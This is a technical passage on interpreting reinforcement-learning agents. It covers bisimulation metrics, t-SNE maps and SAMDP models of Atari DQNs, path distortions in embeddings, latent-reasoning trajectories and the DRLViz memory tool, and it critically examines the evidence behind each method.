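People who say that an agent's network groups "similar situations" usually mean more than similar pixels or values. They mean situations in which the same things can happen. Bisimulation, a notion that reinforcement learning took over from computer science, makes this exact. Two states s and s′ are bisimilar if, for every action a,

R(s, a) = R(s′, a) and P(G | s, a) = P(G | s′, a) for every group G of bisimilar states.

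R is the immediate reward and P is the probability of moving into the group. Bisimilar states give the same immediate reward and lead, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar, so the definition is recursive. An agent that takes the same sequence of actions from either state can expect the same rewards. If a film played behind the Pong table without affecting the game, two states that differed only in the film frame would be bisimilar, no matter how much their pixels differed.

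This is all or nothing, and a minute difference in reward breaks it. Researchers therefore use a bisimulation metric, which measures how far two states are from being bisimilar:

d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ (1 − c)·|R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + c·W(P(·|s, a), P(·|s′, a)) ]

The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the future. W is the Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance, the least average distance over which one has to shift probability to turn one set of possible next states into the other, with d itself as the measure of distance. Checking every action is often impractical, so many methods use an on-policy version that follows only what the agent's policy π does:

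d_π(s, s′) = |r − r′| + γ·W(P_π(·|s), P_π(·|s′))

where r and r′ are the rewards expected under the policy. If the game and the policy involve no chance, this is the sum of the differences between the two future reward sequences, discounted by γ at each step.

Suppose a Pong agent is two decisions from scoring in state X and one decision from scoring in the next state, Y. The rewards are 0, 0, 1 from X and 0, 1, 0 from Y, and we end both sequences there. With γ at 0.99, the values of X and Y are 0.980 and 0.990. A DQN will probably place the two states close together, because they look alike, occur one after the other and have nearly equal values. The bisimulation distance between them is 0 + 0.99·1 + 0.98·1, or 1.97, so this metric puts them far apart because their rewards come at different times.

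Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, cite a proof that the values of two states under the policy differ by at most their on-policy distance. States that are close together therefore have similar values, but two states can still be far apart when their values are similar. The full and nearly empty Space Invaders screens may be an example, since the agent can expect many hits from both but on different schedules.

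The on-policy version can assign zero distance to states that require different actions. For example, suppose two Pong states are top-to-bottom mirror images, and the agent has to move up in one and down in the other, then scores at the same time in both. Their reward sequences are identical, so their on-policy distance is zero. The original metric gives them a large distance because it compares the same action in both states, and moving up saves the point in one but loses it in the other. *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (2022) proposes a metric that can compare actions instead of rewards. A claim that two states are behaviourally similar therefore has to specify whether the agent receives the same rewards or makes the same moves.

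### Maps of encoders trained with and without bisimulation

An ordinary DQN has no term in its objective that rewards such an arrangement. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, added one. Their method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC), trains an encoder that turns each image into 50 numbers. It repeatedly takes two recorded states with encodings z and z′ and adjusts the encoder to reduce

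( ‖z − z′‖₁ − |r − r′| − γ·W₂ )²

The first term is the sum of the absolute differences between the 50 numbers. W₂ is a version of the earth mover's distance between the next encodings that a second network predicts. When the loss is zero, distances between encodings equal the estimated bisimulation distances.

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots that an agent controls from images, with unrelated videos playing in the background. They drew t-SNE maps, coloured by predicted value, for DBC and for a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained to reproduce its input image. Images with the robot in a similar position but with very different backgrounds were neighbours on the DBC map and far apart on the VAE map.

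They also averaged the images from ten nearby points on the DBC map. The robot stayed sharp and the background blurred. This suggests that the points weren't close together just because they came from adjacent moments, since ten consecutive frames would normally have had similar backgrounds as well.

After 10,000 training steps in a driving simulator, one area of the t-SNE map contained states where a dark wall, a bright car, a truck or some other obstacle blocked the road on the right. A second area contained states where the agent's car had tipped onto its side, and a third contained states where the road was clear under various skies. The team describes the states with an obstacle as behaviourally equivalent, but it chose the examples by hand and did not compute the bisimulation distances between them.

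The two robot maps show that how close two states lie depends on what the network was trained to do, but they do not isolate the effect of the bisimulation loss. A VAE has to encode the background to redraw it, so it is an easy baseline to beat. A map of an agent trained on reward alone would have been a closer comparison, but the paper does not include one.

Closeness in such an encoder also depends on the reward used to train it. Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder on a walking task and reused it successfully for standing and running, but they point out that the encoder would not suit a robot that has to pick up objects, because it would have learned to ignore those objects. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) warns that bisimulation may leave out features an agent needs for control when the reward does not depend on them.

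### Later tests of the method

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong found that DBC can fail when rewards are rare. If an agent has seen hardly any reward, nearly all its recorded futures look the same, and the loss pulls the encodings of quite different states towards a single point. States can then be close merely because the agent has not yet discovered what distinguishes them. The encodings can also grow without limit. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong proposed capping the size of the encodings, adding a reward for exploration and training the encoder to recover the action taken between two states.

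They also listed differences between the theory and DBC's loss. DBC uses one distance between encodings and a different one inside W₂, and it relies on a learned model of what happens next. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) repeats these points but notes that later work proved a metric based on W₂ does exist. Even a DBC encoder's distances are therefore estimates of behavioural similarity.

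The most thorough test needs no map. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, compared five methods of this kind with two baselines on 370 combinations of task and distraction. To see whether an encoder ignores a distraction, they measured two average distances between encodings. "Pos" is the distance between two versions of the same state that differ only in the distraction, and "Neg" is the distance between two states drawn at random. They combined these into a denoising factor:

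DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

If changing the background moves an encoding by 1 on average and random states are 4 apart, the factor is 3/5, or 0.6. An encoder that ignores the background scores 1, and one for which changing the background moves the encoding as far as the distance between random states scores 0.

DBC consistently performed worst of the seven methods. A baseline that learned from reward without any metric did reasonably well. On a running task with measurements instead of images as input, that baseline scored 635 and DBC scored 24. Rescaling the encodings with a standard technique raised DBC's score to 343, so part of its weakness came from the implementation. Luo and colleagues also trained separate encoders on the metric loss alone, using data collected by the same kind of agent. These encoders filtered out some of the distraction, but less than encoders trained only to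 predict their own next output. DBC also includes a prediction loss of this kind, so the neat neighbourhoods on Zhang's map may come as much from prediction as from bisimulation. The approach is still in use, and *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) applies an on-policy bisimulation loss to a network that plans ahead.

The denoising factor could also measure how much the DQN ignores the bunkers in Space Invaders. One could redraw the bunkers in all four stacked pictures of late-level screens and run both versions through the DQN. The distance between the two activation vectors could then be compared with the distance between the vectors for random late-level screens. If Mnih and colleagues are right, the factor should be close to 1 late in a level and lower at the start, when the bunkers still matter. Running the same screens through an untrained network would show how much of that difference comes from training.

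## Reading strategies from maps of Atari play

A strategy extends over many decisions, so to read one from a map, the analyst needs to know the order in which the agent moves through the map's regions as well as which game states lie close together. A group at the Technion in Israel made the most developed attempt to read a policy this way, in several overlapping papers. Zahavy and colleagues first interpreted maps by hand. Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Visualizing Dynamics*, and Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, then automated the process. A longer version of *Graying the black box* combines the manual and automated approaches.

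### A map linked to the game

For each of Breakout, Pacman and Seaquest, the group reduced the data for 120,000 game states to 50 principal components, then ran Barnes-Hut t-SNE for 3,000 steps at perplexity 30.

They then loaded the map into an interactive tool. The analyst can click on a point to see the game screen and a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the predicted value. Two buttons let the analyst step backwards and forwards through the game. The points can be coloured by value, by time or by features extracted from the screens. For Breakout, these were the positions of the paddle and the ball, the ball's direction, the number of missing bricks and whether a column was clear of bricks. They also made three-dimensional t-SNE maps, with arrows from each state to the next.

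They used these aids to outline groups on the map by eye and to describe what the screens in each group had in common. The colours could show only features that someone had thought to extract.

### Options

The group describes what it found in terms of options. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option as a course of action with three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the agent can start it;
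- a policy, which chooses the actions while it lasts;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

Their example is opening a door. The option is available only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. Zahavy and colleagues use a looser, visual criterion. They call a group of points an option if the agent enters and leaves it through clearly defined areas of the map.

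A DQN cannot follow an option in the full sense of choosing it and then remembering the choice. Sutton and colleagues point out that when an agent chooses among options lasting several steps, its next action usually depends on the option it is following as well as the current state. A DQN takes only the last four frames as input, and the same four frames always produce the same Q-values. It can still behave as if it were following an option when the screen shows its progress, as the missing bricks do in Breakout. An option on a DQN's map therefore describes what the policy does in one region, and one can divide any policy into regions.

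### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle and into layers of bricks at the top of the screen. Each hit destroys a brick and earns a reward. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the bricks and send the ball through it. The ball then bounces around above the bricks, destroying many of them with little risk of getting past the paddle.

Zahavy and colleagues outlined nine groups on their map:

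| Group | What the screens show |
|---|---|
| 1 | The ball is heading for the unfinished tunnel on the left |
| 2 | The ball is on the right |
| 3 | The ball is bouncing back from the tunnel after hitting bricks |
| 4 and 6 | The ball is above the bricks |
| 5 | The tunnel is open, but the ball is below the bricks |
| 7 | The ball has passed through an unfinished tunnel because of a bug in the emulator |
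| 8 | The game is ending |
| 9 | The game is starting |

They concluded that the agent had learned to first carve a tunnel on the left and then keep the ball above the bricks for as long as possible. Once the agent entered groups 1–3, it stayed there until the tunnel was open. The predicted value rose as the agent cleared bricks from the tunnel and peaked when the tunnel opened. On the three-dimensional map, every transition from groups 1–3 to groups 4–7 passed through a single point.

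The rules of the game account for part of this pattern. Bricks do not return until the player has cleared the screen, so anyone who opens a tunnel, even by luck, moves from states without a tunnel to states with one and cannot go back. This agent may differ from other players in digging on the left and in how reliably it does so. The analyst can measure both without a map by counting the games in which a column on the left clears first and comparing that count with other players' counts.

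The team inferred from group 7 that the representation reflects the game's dynamics and not only the pixels, because the agent assigned these states the same high values as the other tunnel states. The high values suggest that the network predicts many hits once the ball is above the bricks, whether or not the tunnel is complete. But the group's separate position on the map could come from the pixels, since these screens show the ball above a wall that is still closed. A map of the raw pixels would show whether the bug states already form a group without the network.

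Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested a related claim, that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels, using a version of the game that let them rearrange the bricks, ball and paddle. In the original position, their agent's saliency map was bright around the tunnel. If the agent had a general notion of a tunnel, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel when they shifted or mirrored the bricks. It did not, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle too. Their agent was not a DQN, and they measured saliency rather than where the agent sent the ball, so the result does not refute the reading of Zahavy's map. But it raises the question of whether the agent behind that map learned a general strategy of aiming at tunnels or a routine that works only on the left, which the map cannot settle.

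Atrey and colleagues also collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers. All the claims were based on saliency maps, and only three had further experimental support. One of the 46 came from Zahavy's team, who noticed that the second screen of bricks differs from the first only in the displayed score. Agents of the time earned about half of the possible points, roughly one screen's worth. Saliency maps highlighted the score, so the team suspected that the network relied on those pixels and failed to recognise the second screen as the same task. They proposed training an agent that cannot see the score, which would test this idea.

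Colouring the Breakout map by time showed that when only a few bricks were left, the agent kept returning to the same states while the ball bounced along a fixed path without hitting any of them. This weakness is easier to confirm because the loop is visible in the recording.

### The bonus bricks in Pacman

In Pacman, the agent collects bricks in a maze while avoiding two ghosts. Each corner holds a bonus brick that makes the ghosts harmless for a short time. On the map, the groups of screens differed in predicted value and in the number of bricks left. Screens within a group shared a pattern of remaining bricks and an agent location.

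The team traced the agent's route by following the groups in order. The agent first went to the bottom-left bonus brick, then to the top right, the bottom right and finally the top left. In another group of states, it hid from the ghosts in the top-left corner. A histogram of when it collected each bonus brick showed that the timing and order were very consistent. This histogram is the strongest evidence for the team's interpretation because it comes from the recorded play and does not depend on t-SNE.

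It is less clear whether the consistent route is evidence of planning. Baram and colleagues treat Atari games as deterministic, and the DQN made a random move only 5% of the time, so games that start the same way tend to continue the same way. This would happen whether the agent is planning to visit the corners in turn or has learned a suitable move for each screen along one familiar route. Starting the agent in an unfamiliar part of the maze, or removing one bonus brick, would help to distinguish these explanations.

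The network assigned lower values to one group of screens, which contained a bonus box worth 100 points. The team attributed this to the training procedure, which caps every reward at 1, so the box counts for no more than an ordinary brick. The cap explains why the box didn't raise the value, but not why the value was lower. That may be because fewer bricks remained when the box appeared.

### The first and last states of a game

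The maps also helped the team check how the DQN handled the beginning and end of a game. Training correctly treats states that end the game as having no future reward, and these states all landed in a single zone. Initial states, in which zeros replace the missing frames, also formed separate zones, but the network predicted the wrong values for them. The team suggested replacing the zeros with copies of the first frame and testing whether the predictions improve.

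In this case, the map pointed to a specific fault that one can check without the map, by comparing the predicted values with the rewards that followed. Debugging like this is less ambitious than reading a strategy from the map, but it requires fewer assumptions.

### From groups to a model

Baram and colleagues concede that the earlier claim to have observed skills lacked quantitative evidence, and they call the manual method tedious. They replace it with the semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP). A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. The SAMDP replaces single states with clusters and single actions with skills, each taking the agent from one cluster to another over a variable number of steps.

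A small maze shows why the result depends on how one represents the states. An agent has to fetch a ball and return. Its routes out and back overlap, so clustering by position mixes two different skills. The researchers therefore left the coordinates (x, y) unchanged on the way out and replaced them with (2L − x, y) on the way back, where L is the width of the maze. In a maze 10 squares wide, for example, the square (3, 4) becomes (17, 4) on the way back. The clusters then matched the skills. The researchers supplied this helpful representation by hand, but they claim that a DQN playing Atari learns one on its own.

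For the Atari games, they described each state by three numbers, its two t-SNE coordinates and the DQN's value estimate, all rescaled to the same variance. The value therefore accounts for a third of the average squared distance between two states. They grouped the states with a version of k-means that takes time into account. For each point, it also considers the w points before and after in the same game, and picks the cluster j whose centre μⱼ minimises

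Σₛ ‖xₛ − μⱼ‖², with s running from t − w to t + w

Suppose two centres lie at 0 and 10 on a line, and three successive points lie at 4, 6 and 4. On its own, the middle point belongs to the centre at 10. With w = 1, the squared distances across its window sum to 16 + 36 + 16 = 68 for the centre at 0 and 36 + 16 + 36 = 88 for the centre at 10, so it is assigned to the centre at 0, along with its neighbours. This is equivalent to replacing each point with the average of its window before assigning it, and it removes brief excursions into other clusters.

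The researchers estimated the model's transition probabilities by counting the agent's moves between clusters. If the agent leaves a cluster 40 times and goes to three others 30, 8 and 2 times, the probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. They also recorded the average time and reward between clusters. They ignored very short visits and removed transitions with a probability below 0.1, which would remove the third transition in this example. They later cited the small number of transitions as a sign that the clusters are localised in time, but the cutoff is partly responsible for that small number.

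Ben Zrihem and colleagues described their study as a work in progress. They used 20 clusters and kept the model with the most predictable transitions between them. In their Breakout model, one cluster had a single main exit, and its average screen showed the agent carving the left tunnel. Two others had many exits and blurred average screens. The clearest clusters were therefore much better evidence than the rest that the agent's play can be described in terms of skills.

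### Four criteria and 10,000 random models

In the later version, the researchers varied the number of clusters from 15 to 25 and w from 1 to 7, which gives 77 combinations. They ranked the models by four criteria, all of which should be low:

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Value error | The gap between the value the model computes for each cluster and the DQN's average estimate there |
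| Inertia | The squared distances of points from their cluster centres |
| Intensity factor | How many steps leave a cluster, compared with those that stay in it |
| Entropy | How hard it is to predict the next cluster, weighted by cluster size |

They compared the top model on each of the four lists, then the top two, and so on until one model appeared on all four. The criteria conflict because a larger window gives longer stays and fewer transitions but more spread-out clusters.

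To test the chosen model, they built 10,000 others by assigning states to clusters at random. None did better on any criterion. This shows that the clusters are related to the states, which was already expected because successive states of a game are nearly identical. With 20 random clusters, the next state has a 1 in 20 chance of being in the same cluster, so an average visit lasts about 1.05 decisions. Almost any grouping that keeps neighbouring moments together will produce longer visits. K-means also minimises inertia directly, so it was bound to do better than random clusters on that criterion.

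A model that clusters states only by when they occur would pass much of the test. It could cut every game into 20 equal stretches and put all the first stretches in cluster 1, all the second stretches in cluster 2, and so on. Each cluster then leads only to the next, so the entropy is zero. In a game of 2,000 decisions, each stretch holds 100 states, and nearly every step stays inside its cluster. This model beats random clusters on entropy and intensity without containing any information about strategy. A more demanding comparison would keep the chosen model's sequence of clusters but shift it along the recording, so that visits to each cluster last as long as before but no longer match the states. Inertia and value error would then show whether the match between clusters and states matters.

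### Value on both sides of the test

The researchers also cite the close agreement between the model's values and the DQN's as evidence that the model fits. The model computes its values from the rewards and transitions, by solving

v(i) = R(i) + Σⱼ P(i,j)·γᵏ·v(j)

where R(i) is the average discounted reward collected between entering cluster i and entering the next one, and k is the time this takes. (The papers print the solution of this equation with a plus sign where it needs a minus, presumably by mistake.)

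There is reason to expect the agreement whether or not the clusters are skills, though it is not automatic, since the rewards come from the game. If DQN training succeeds, each state's value matches the next reward plus γ times the next state's value. The same relation holds over k steps, from the moment the agent enters one cluster to the moment it enters the next. If all states in a cluster also have nearly the same value, replacing the individual values with cluster averages gives the model's equation. Using value as one of the three clustering coordinates makes the values within a cluster more alike. A good fit may therefore show only that the DQN's estimates are consistent and that each cluster covers a narrow range of values. Dividing the states into 20 bands by value alone would be a useful comparison.

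### Clustering on the map

The researchers say they chose map coordinates because t-SNE produces a compact, well-separated picture that is quick and easy to cluster. They also tried the activations without t-SNE, but found that using the map coordinates with value was fast and gave "nice results". To draw the model, Ben Zrihem and colleagues tried standard graph layouts and found it clearer to place each cluster at its average position on the map.

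These are good reasons for a display, but errors in the map carry over into a model meant to describe the agent. As the counterexamples to cluster readings showed, t-SNE can draw well-separated groups when the separation in activation space is weak. If it splits a continuous passage of play into two groups, the trajectory appears to jump between them, and the model may record the end of one skill and the start of another. Baram and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in the clustering affect the skills they find, and the same is true of flaws in the map.

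The map can also group states by time before the clustering starts, because a state's neighbours may all be adjacent moments of play. Clusters drawn on the map can therefore be localised in time whatever the agent has learned. To see which skills still appear without this effect, researchers could remove neighbours from the same episode, cluster the 50 principal components instead of the map, and repeat the analysis with other random seeds.

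### Good games, bad games and the eject button

Other evaluations compared the model with the agent's scores. For each cluster, the researchers used the model to predict which next cluster would lead to the highest reward. In most clusters, total rewards were higher in games where the agent made that transition more often. The longer paper tested the model on games that weren't used to build it. The transitions the model predicted to be best were more similar to those in the highest-scoring new games than to those in the lowest-scoring ones. This is better evidence than the random models provide, because it links the transitions to results in new games. It still doesn't show that the agent's choice of route caused the higher scores, since the agent has more chances to reach high-reward clusters in a longer game.

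The last evaluation concerned shared autonomy, in which a person or another system takes over from an agent at critical moments. The researchers built a model from 100 games and estimated two sets of transition probabilities, T⁺ from the games with the highest rewards and T⁻ from those with the lowest. They then followed 60 new games through the clusters. As soon as the transitions so far were more likely under T⁻ than under T⁺, they pressed an "eject button" and ended the game. Baram and colleagues report these average scores:

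| Game | All games | Games not ejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | +36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | +20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | +4.7% |

The reported performance gain comes from leaving the ejected games out of the average, not from better play by the agent. Nobody took over those games. Suppose five games score 200 and five score 400, for an average of 300. Ejecting four of the games that scored 200 raises the average to 367, a 22% increase, although no score has changed. A real gain would require a substitute player who does better than the agent from the point of ejection.

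The experiment shows that the model can pick out games that are likely to go badly, at least in Breakout and Seaquest. The 11-point difference in Pacman has no error estimate and could be due to chance. The warning's usefulness depends on how early it comes and how many games it stops, but the papers report neither. They also do not compare the model with simpler warning signs, such as the number of lives left, the score so far or the DQN's own value estimate. If one of these did equally well, the clusters would add nothing to the prediction.

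### From a summary of play to a hierarchy

The evaluations support the SAMDP as a compact summary of recorded play that also gives some information about how new games will turn out. The researchers go further and say that the DQN has learned an internal model of the game and a hierarchy of skills. Saulières's survey reports that they identified this hierarchy. However, a summary of an agent's behaviour can have levels that the network itself lacks, just as a thermostat's day can be divided into heating and waiting even though the device only compares two temperatures.

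Zahavy and colleagues also attribute the DQN's success to these hierarchies, but their own results make this doubtful. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they also found groups and an option, in which the agent collects a diver and eventually surfaces to refill its oxygen. But they report that the DQN scores about 5,000 points in Seaquest, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. If the same kind of structure appears in a game the agent plays badly, that structure alone cannot explain why the agent plays other games well.

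## Following episodes and memory across a map

Joining the points of one episode in the order the agent visited them gives a path across the map. If the episode has activation vectors h₁, h₂, …, h_T at map positions y₁, y₂, …, y_T, the path consists of straight lines from y₁ to y₂, from y₂ to y₃ and so on. Only the endpoints of these lines represent recorded activations. Two paths that cross on the map may never come near each other in the 512-dimensional activation space.

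t-SNE has no information about time, so shuffling the rows of the activation table would not change any affinity or the loss of any map. Successive moments end up together only if their activation vectors are close and the optimisation keeps them together. People tend to read a smooth stretch of an episode's path as one continuing activity, a return as a recurring situation, and a jump as a switch to something new, as with the transitions between Breakout clusters.

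### How a smooth path comes apart

Suppose an agent patrols a circuit and returns to its starting point after twelve decisions. Its activation vectors lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 10 in activation space, so every step, including the last one back to the start, is 5.2 long. A circle fits in a plane, so a ring would be a good map of these states, but t-SNE can stop at a local optimum. Suppose it produces two parallel strands instead, with states 1 to 6 at (1, 0) to (6, 0) and states 7 to 12 at (1, 8) to (6, 8). This invented layout shows how a tear in the map distorts the agent's path.

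| Pair of states | Distance in activation space | Distance on the map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, or any other consecutive pair within a strand | 5.2 | 1 |
| 6 and 7, or 12 and 1 | 5.2 | 9.4 |
| 1 and 7, on opposite sides of the circle | 20 | 8 |

The path now seems to move smoothly, jump, move smoothly and jump back, although all twelve steps are the same length. The map also places states 1 and 7, which are opposite each other on the circle, closer together than the consecutive states 6 and 7.

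A tear like this can last because t-SNE's attraction weakens across a wide gap. For a given affinity, the pull between two points at map distance d is proportional to d/(1 + d²), which is 0.5 at a distance of 1, about 0.1 at 9.4 and 0.02 at 50. Neighbours on the same strand therefore pull each loose end strongly, while neighbours across the gap pull it weakly and any points in between push it back.

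The speed of a path across the map is as unreliable as its jumps. t-SNE adapts its bandwidth to each data point, so steps of 0.1 in activation space while the agent waits can look about as long as steps of 1 while it moves.

A long step in activation space can result from a large change in the input, without any change in the network's evaluation of the game. The weights stay fixed during a recording, so the activation vector of a DQN changes only when its input does. Losing a life or reaching a new screen changes much of the input at once. The analyst can divide the length of each step in activation space by the size of the corresponding change in the 28,224 input numbers. If this ratio is ordinary at the jump, the jump mostly reflects a change on the screen. A moment is worth a closer look if the activations moved a long way while the screen hardly changed.

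### Development drawn as islands

The primate brain cells in the comparison by de Bodt and colleagues show the same problem in real data. The cells came from organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in a laboratory, at ages from 0 to 120 days. Development is continuous, and the researchers knew the age of every sample independently of the maps. t-SNE, and to a lesser extent UMAP, emphasised separate groups of cells and did not show the progression from young to old. The progression did appear with PHATE (potential of heat-diffusion for affinity-based trajectory embedding) and with Laplacian eigenmaps, which chooses coordinates that change as little as possible between neighbouring points. The first coordinate of Laplacian eigenmaps corresponded to developmental time.

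Measuring a cell's gene activity destroys the cell, so no single cell in these data has a path. The order comes from comparing samples of different ages. A recording of an agent contains the true order of its states, so tears in its map are easier to detect.

Like t-SNE, PHATE starts by giving nearby points high affinities, but it then turns these into the probabilities of a random walk. For each point, it calculates where a walker starting there is likely to be after a number of steps. Two points count as close if their walkers tend to end up in the same places, even if the points are not direct neighbours. Finally, PHATE uses multidimensional scaling to place the points on a map so that the distances between all pairs match the differences between their walkers' likely locations as well as possible. On the patrol circuit, suppose a walker stays put, moves forward or moves back with probability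 1/3 each. After two moves, the distribution of places reached from state 1 overlaps with that from state 2 by 6/9, state 3 by 4/9, state 4 by 2/9 and state 5 by 1/9. Longer walks extend this gradual decline around the loop. Cutting the loop would therefore distort many distances at once, whereas t-SNE sets the affinity of all but the nearest neighbours to almost zero.

*Cell cycle controls long-range calcium signaling in the regenerating epidermis*, which followed signals between skin cells over time, used PHATE because t-SNE and UMAP "tend to shatter trajectory structure". This fairly describes the organoid maps, but PHATE has the opposite weakness. De Bodt's team found its map of the Wikipedia paragraphs harder to interpret than the t-SNE map, probably because the data have no prominent continuous structure. Laplacian eigenmaps squeezed whole classes of mouse brain cells nearly into single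 points.

Standard PHATE also ignores time. A variant called t-PHATE takes the order of the measurements into account, and *Deep multimodal representations and classification of first-episode psychosis via live face processing* used it to display the hidden states of a network with memory. Such a map helps readers follow a sequence, but its smoothness is weak evidence about the network because t-PHATE uses the time order to place the points.

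### Measuring a path without drawing it

A study of language models shows how to keep the measurements separate from the picture. Some models work through a problem in a few steps of hidden activations before answering, instead of writing out their reasoning. In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) treated these steps as a path. They used small models trained by two methods, CODI and COCONUT, on 8,792 school mathematics problems. For each problem, a model produced six vectors, z₁ to z₆, each containing 768 numbers.

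The team drew the paths with five methods: PCA, t-SNE, UMAP, PHATE and dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), which fits a linear rule for getting from each vector to the next. They used these projections only for display and computed their measures from the original vectors. Three of the measures carry over directly to an agent's episodes:

- The step length is ‖z(t+1) − z(t)‖. Adding up all the steps gives the length of the path.
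- The direction consistency is the cosine of the angle between one step and the next. It is 1 if the path continues straight on, 0 if it turns at a right angle and −1 if it reverses.
- The local expansion is the logarithm of a step's length divided by the length of the step before. For steps of 4, 2 and 3, it is ln(2/4) = −0.69 and then ln(3/2) = 0.41.

By these measures, the CODI model's steps tended to shrink, while the COCONUT model had one step much longer than the one before it. Training that tied each hidden step to a written reasoning step removed this jump in length.

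Numbers computed in the original space also need a baseline. Duraipandian and colleagues report that CODI's successive steps mostly pointed in opposing directions. But six points drawn independently from one cloud would also give negative cosines between successive steps, averaging about −0.5. For any three points in a row, the middle one is added in the first step and subtracted in the second, so a random deviation that lengthens the first step tends to turn the second one back. Shuffling the six vectors and recomputing the cosine would show how much of the reversal depends on their order. The local expansion compares only the lengths of successive steps, so a positive value does not confirm the team's suggestion that the model is exploring several lines of reasoning.

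The team reads two plots of the same vectors in contradictory ways. On the DMD plot, the COCONUT vectors start near the centre and spread outwards by the last step, which the team interprets as expansion. On the t-SNE map, many of the last-step vectors gather in one island, which the team interprets as collapse into a small region. The size of a t-SNE island does not measure spread, so the plots need not conflict, but finding out which reading is right would require computing the spread of the original vectors at each step. Although the team distinguishes displaying the vectors from measuring them, it still bases some conclusions about how the models reason on the shapes of the DMD plots. The paper's claims about path length also conflict, since the discussion links correct answers from CODI to shorter paths, while the appendix reports slightly longer ones.

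### Checking an apparent jump

The most direct way to check a gap in an agent's path on the map is to measure the length of that step in activation space. If it is about as long as the episode's median step, the map has split a continuous path. If it is longer than nearly all the other steps, the activations did move a long way at that moment. Another check is whether the two states are among each other's nearest neighbours in activation space. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents software for finding such errors. In one of its examples, UMAP started from random positions and split a population of immune cells into groups on opposite sides of a larger cluster. The gap between the groups was artificial, because they shared many neighbours in the data.

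Repeating the map with other random seeds shows whether the gap depends on the points' starting positions, provided those positions are random. Kobak and Berens found that the broad arrangement from a PCA start survives the optimisation, so if every run starts from PCA, a gap that reappears each time may come from that shared start. If the gap moves to another part of the episode under a new seed, it is a tear. A gap that stays in place may still be false, because the same features of the data can produce it in every run, so this check cannot replace measuring the step length.

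PCA never moves two points further apart, so a jump on a PCA plot drawn without rescaling the axes is a real jump in activation space. A smooth PCA path may still miss a long step along one of the dropped directions. For the patrol circuit, the first two principal components would keep the ring intact and show that both jumps on the t-SNE map are false.

De Bodt and colleagues mention persistent homology, a test for closed loops. It grows a ball around every point and records when a hole forms and when it fills. On the patrol circuit, the balls touch at a radius of 2.6 and enclose a hole, which lasts until they cover the centre at a radius of 10. A hole that persists over such a wide range indicates a loop in activation space, even if the map has cut that loop.

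### When the same screen gives different activations

So far, a step in activation space has reflected a change in the input. This no longer holds for agents with memory. In many tasks the agent receives only part of the information about its situation, which Saulières describes as partial observability. A DQN sees four pictures, or about a quarter of a second of play, so it cannot use anything that left the screen earlier. A recurrent network adds a memory by feeding its previous activation vector back in with the new observation:

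h(t) = δ( f(t), h(t−1) )

Here f(t) is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from the observation at time t, and δ is the trained rule that updates the memory. Two identical observations give the same f(t), but their activation vectors can differ if the agent saw different things beforehand.

A common type of recurrent network is the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Each unit's new value is a weighted average of its old value and a candidate computed from the new input, and the network sets the weights, or gates, at every step. Suppose one unit jumps to 1 when the agent sees a key. Afterwards the candidate is 0, and the gate keeps 99% of the old value at each step. After 20 steps facing a blank wall, the unit is at 0.82. In an episode without a key, it would be at 0 even though the screen showed the same wall.

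On a map of a recurrent agent, two identical screens may lie far apart because the network's memory holds different histories, not because the map is wrong. To check, the analyst can select pairs with nearly identical observations and compare their distances in activation space. If pairs with different histories are clearly further apart than pairs with similar histories, memory accounts for part of the separation.

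The gates also make paths smoother. When a GRU keeps most of its old values, its hidden state changes little from one step to the next, however much the screen changes. A long smooth strand on the map may therefore show only that the memory changes slowly, not that the agent is following a plan or completing a subtask.

### DRLViz

*DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) is an interactive tool for examining such memories. Its main example is an agent with a 128-unit GRU in ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The agent has a 90-degree field of view and must collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere, in that order, within 525 steps. Picking up an item out of order ends the episode. The walls, items and agent start in random places each time, so a fixed sequence of moves will not work.

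The tool shows the agent's memory during one episode as a heat map, with time running from left to right and one row per unit. Timelines below it show facts from the simulator, such as whether an item is in view. Each point on a t-SNE map represents one time step, and drawing a loop around a group of points selects the same moments in the heat map. A plan of the room shows where the agent was at those moments. The t-SNE map is better suited to finding moments in the recording this way than to serving as evidence.

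Three experts in reinforcement learning each used the tool for up to 35 minutes, and all rated the t-SNE view the most useful. One of them selected a group on the map. It covered an unbroken stretch from the start of the episode until the green armour came into view, which he interpreted as the agent's first objective, finding that armour. He then found a memory unit that was negative during this stretch and positive afterwards, and took this as a signal that the agent had seen the green armour. In other episodes, the unit was near zero when the agent started with no armour in view, so he concluded instead that it recorded whether the agent had seen any armour. It also stayed positive after the agent had collected the green armour while the red one was still in view, so he added that it encoded that event too.

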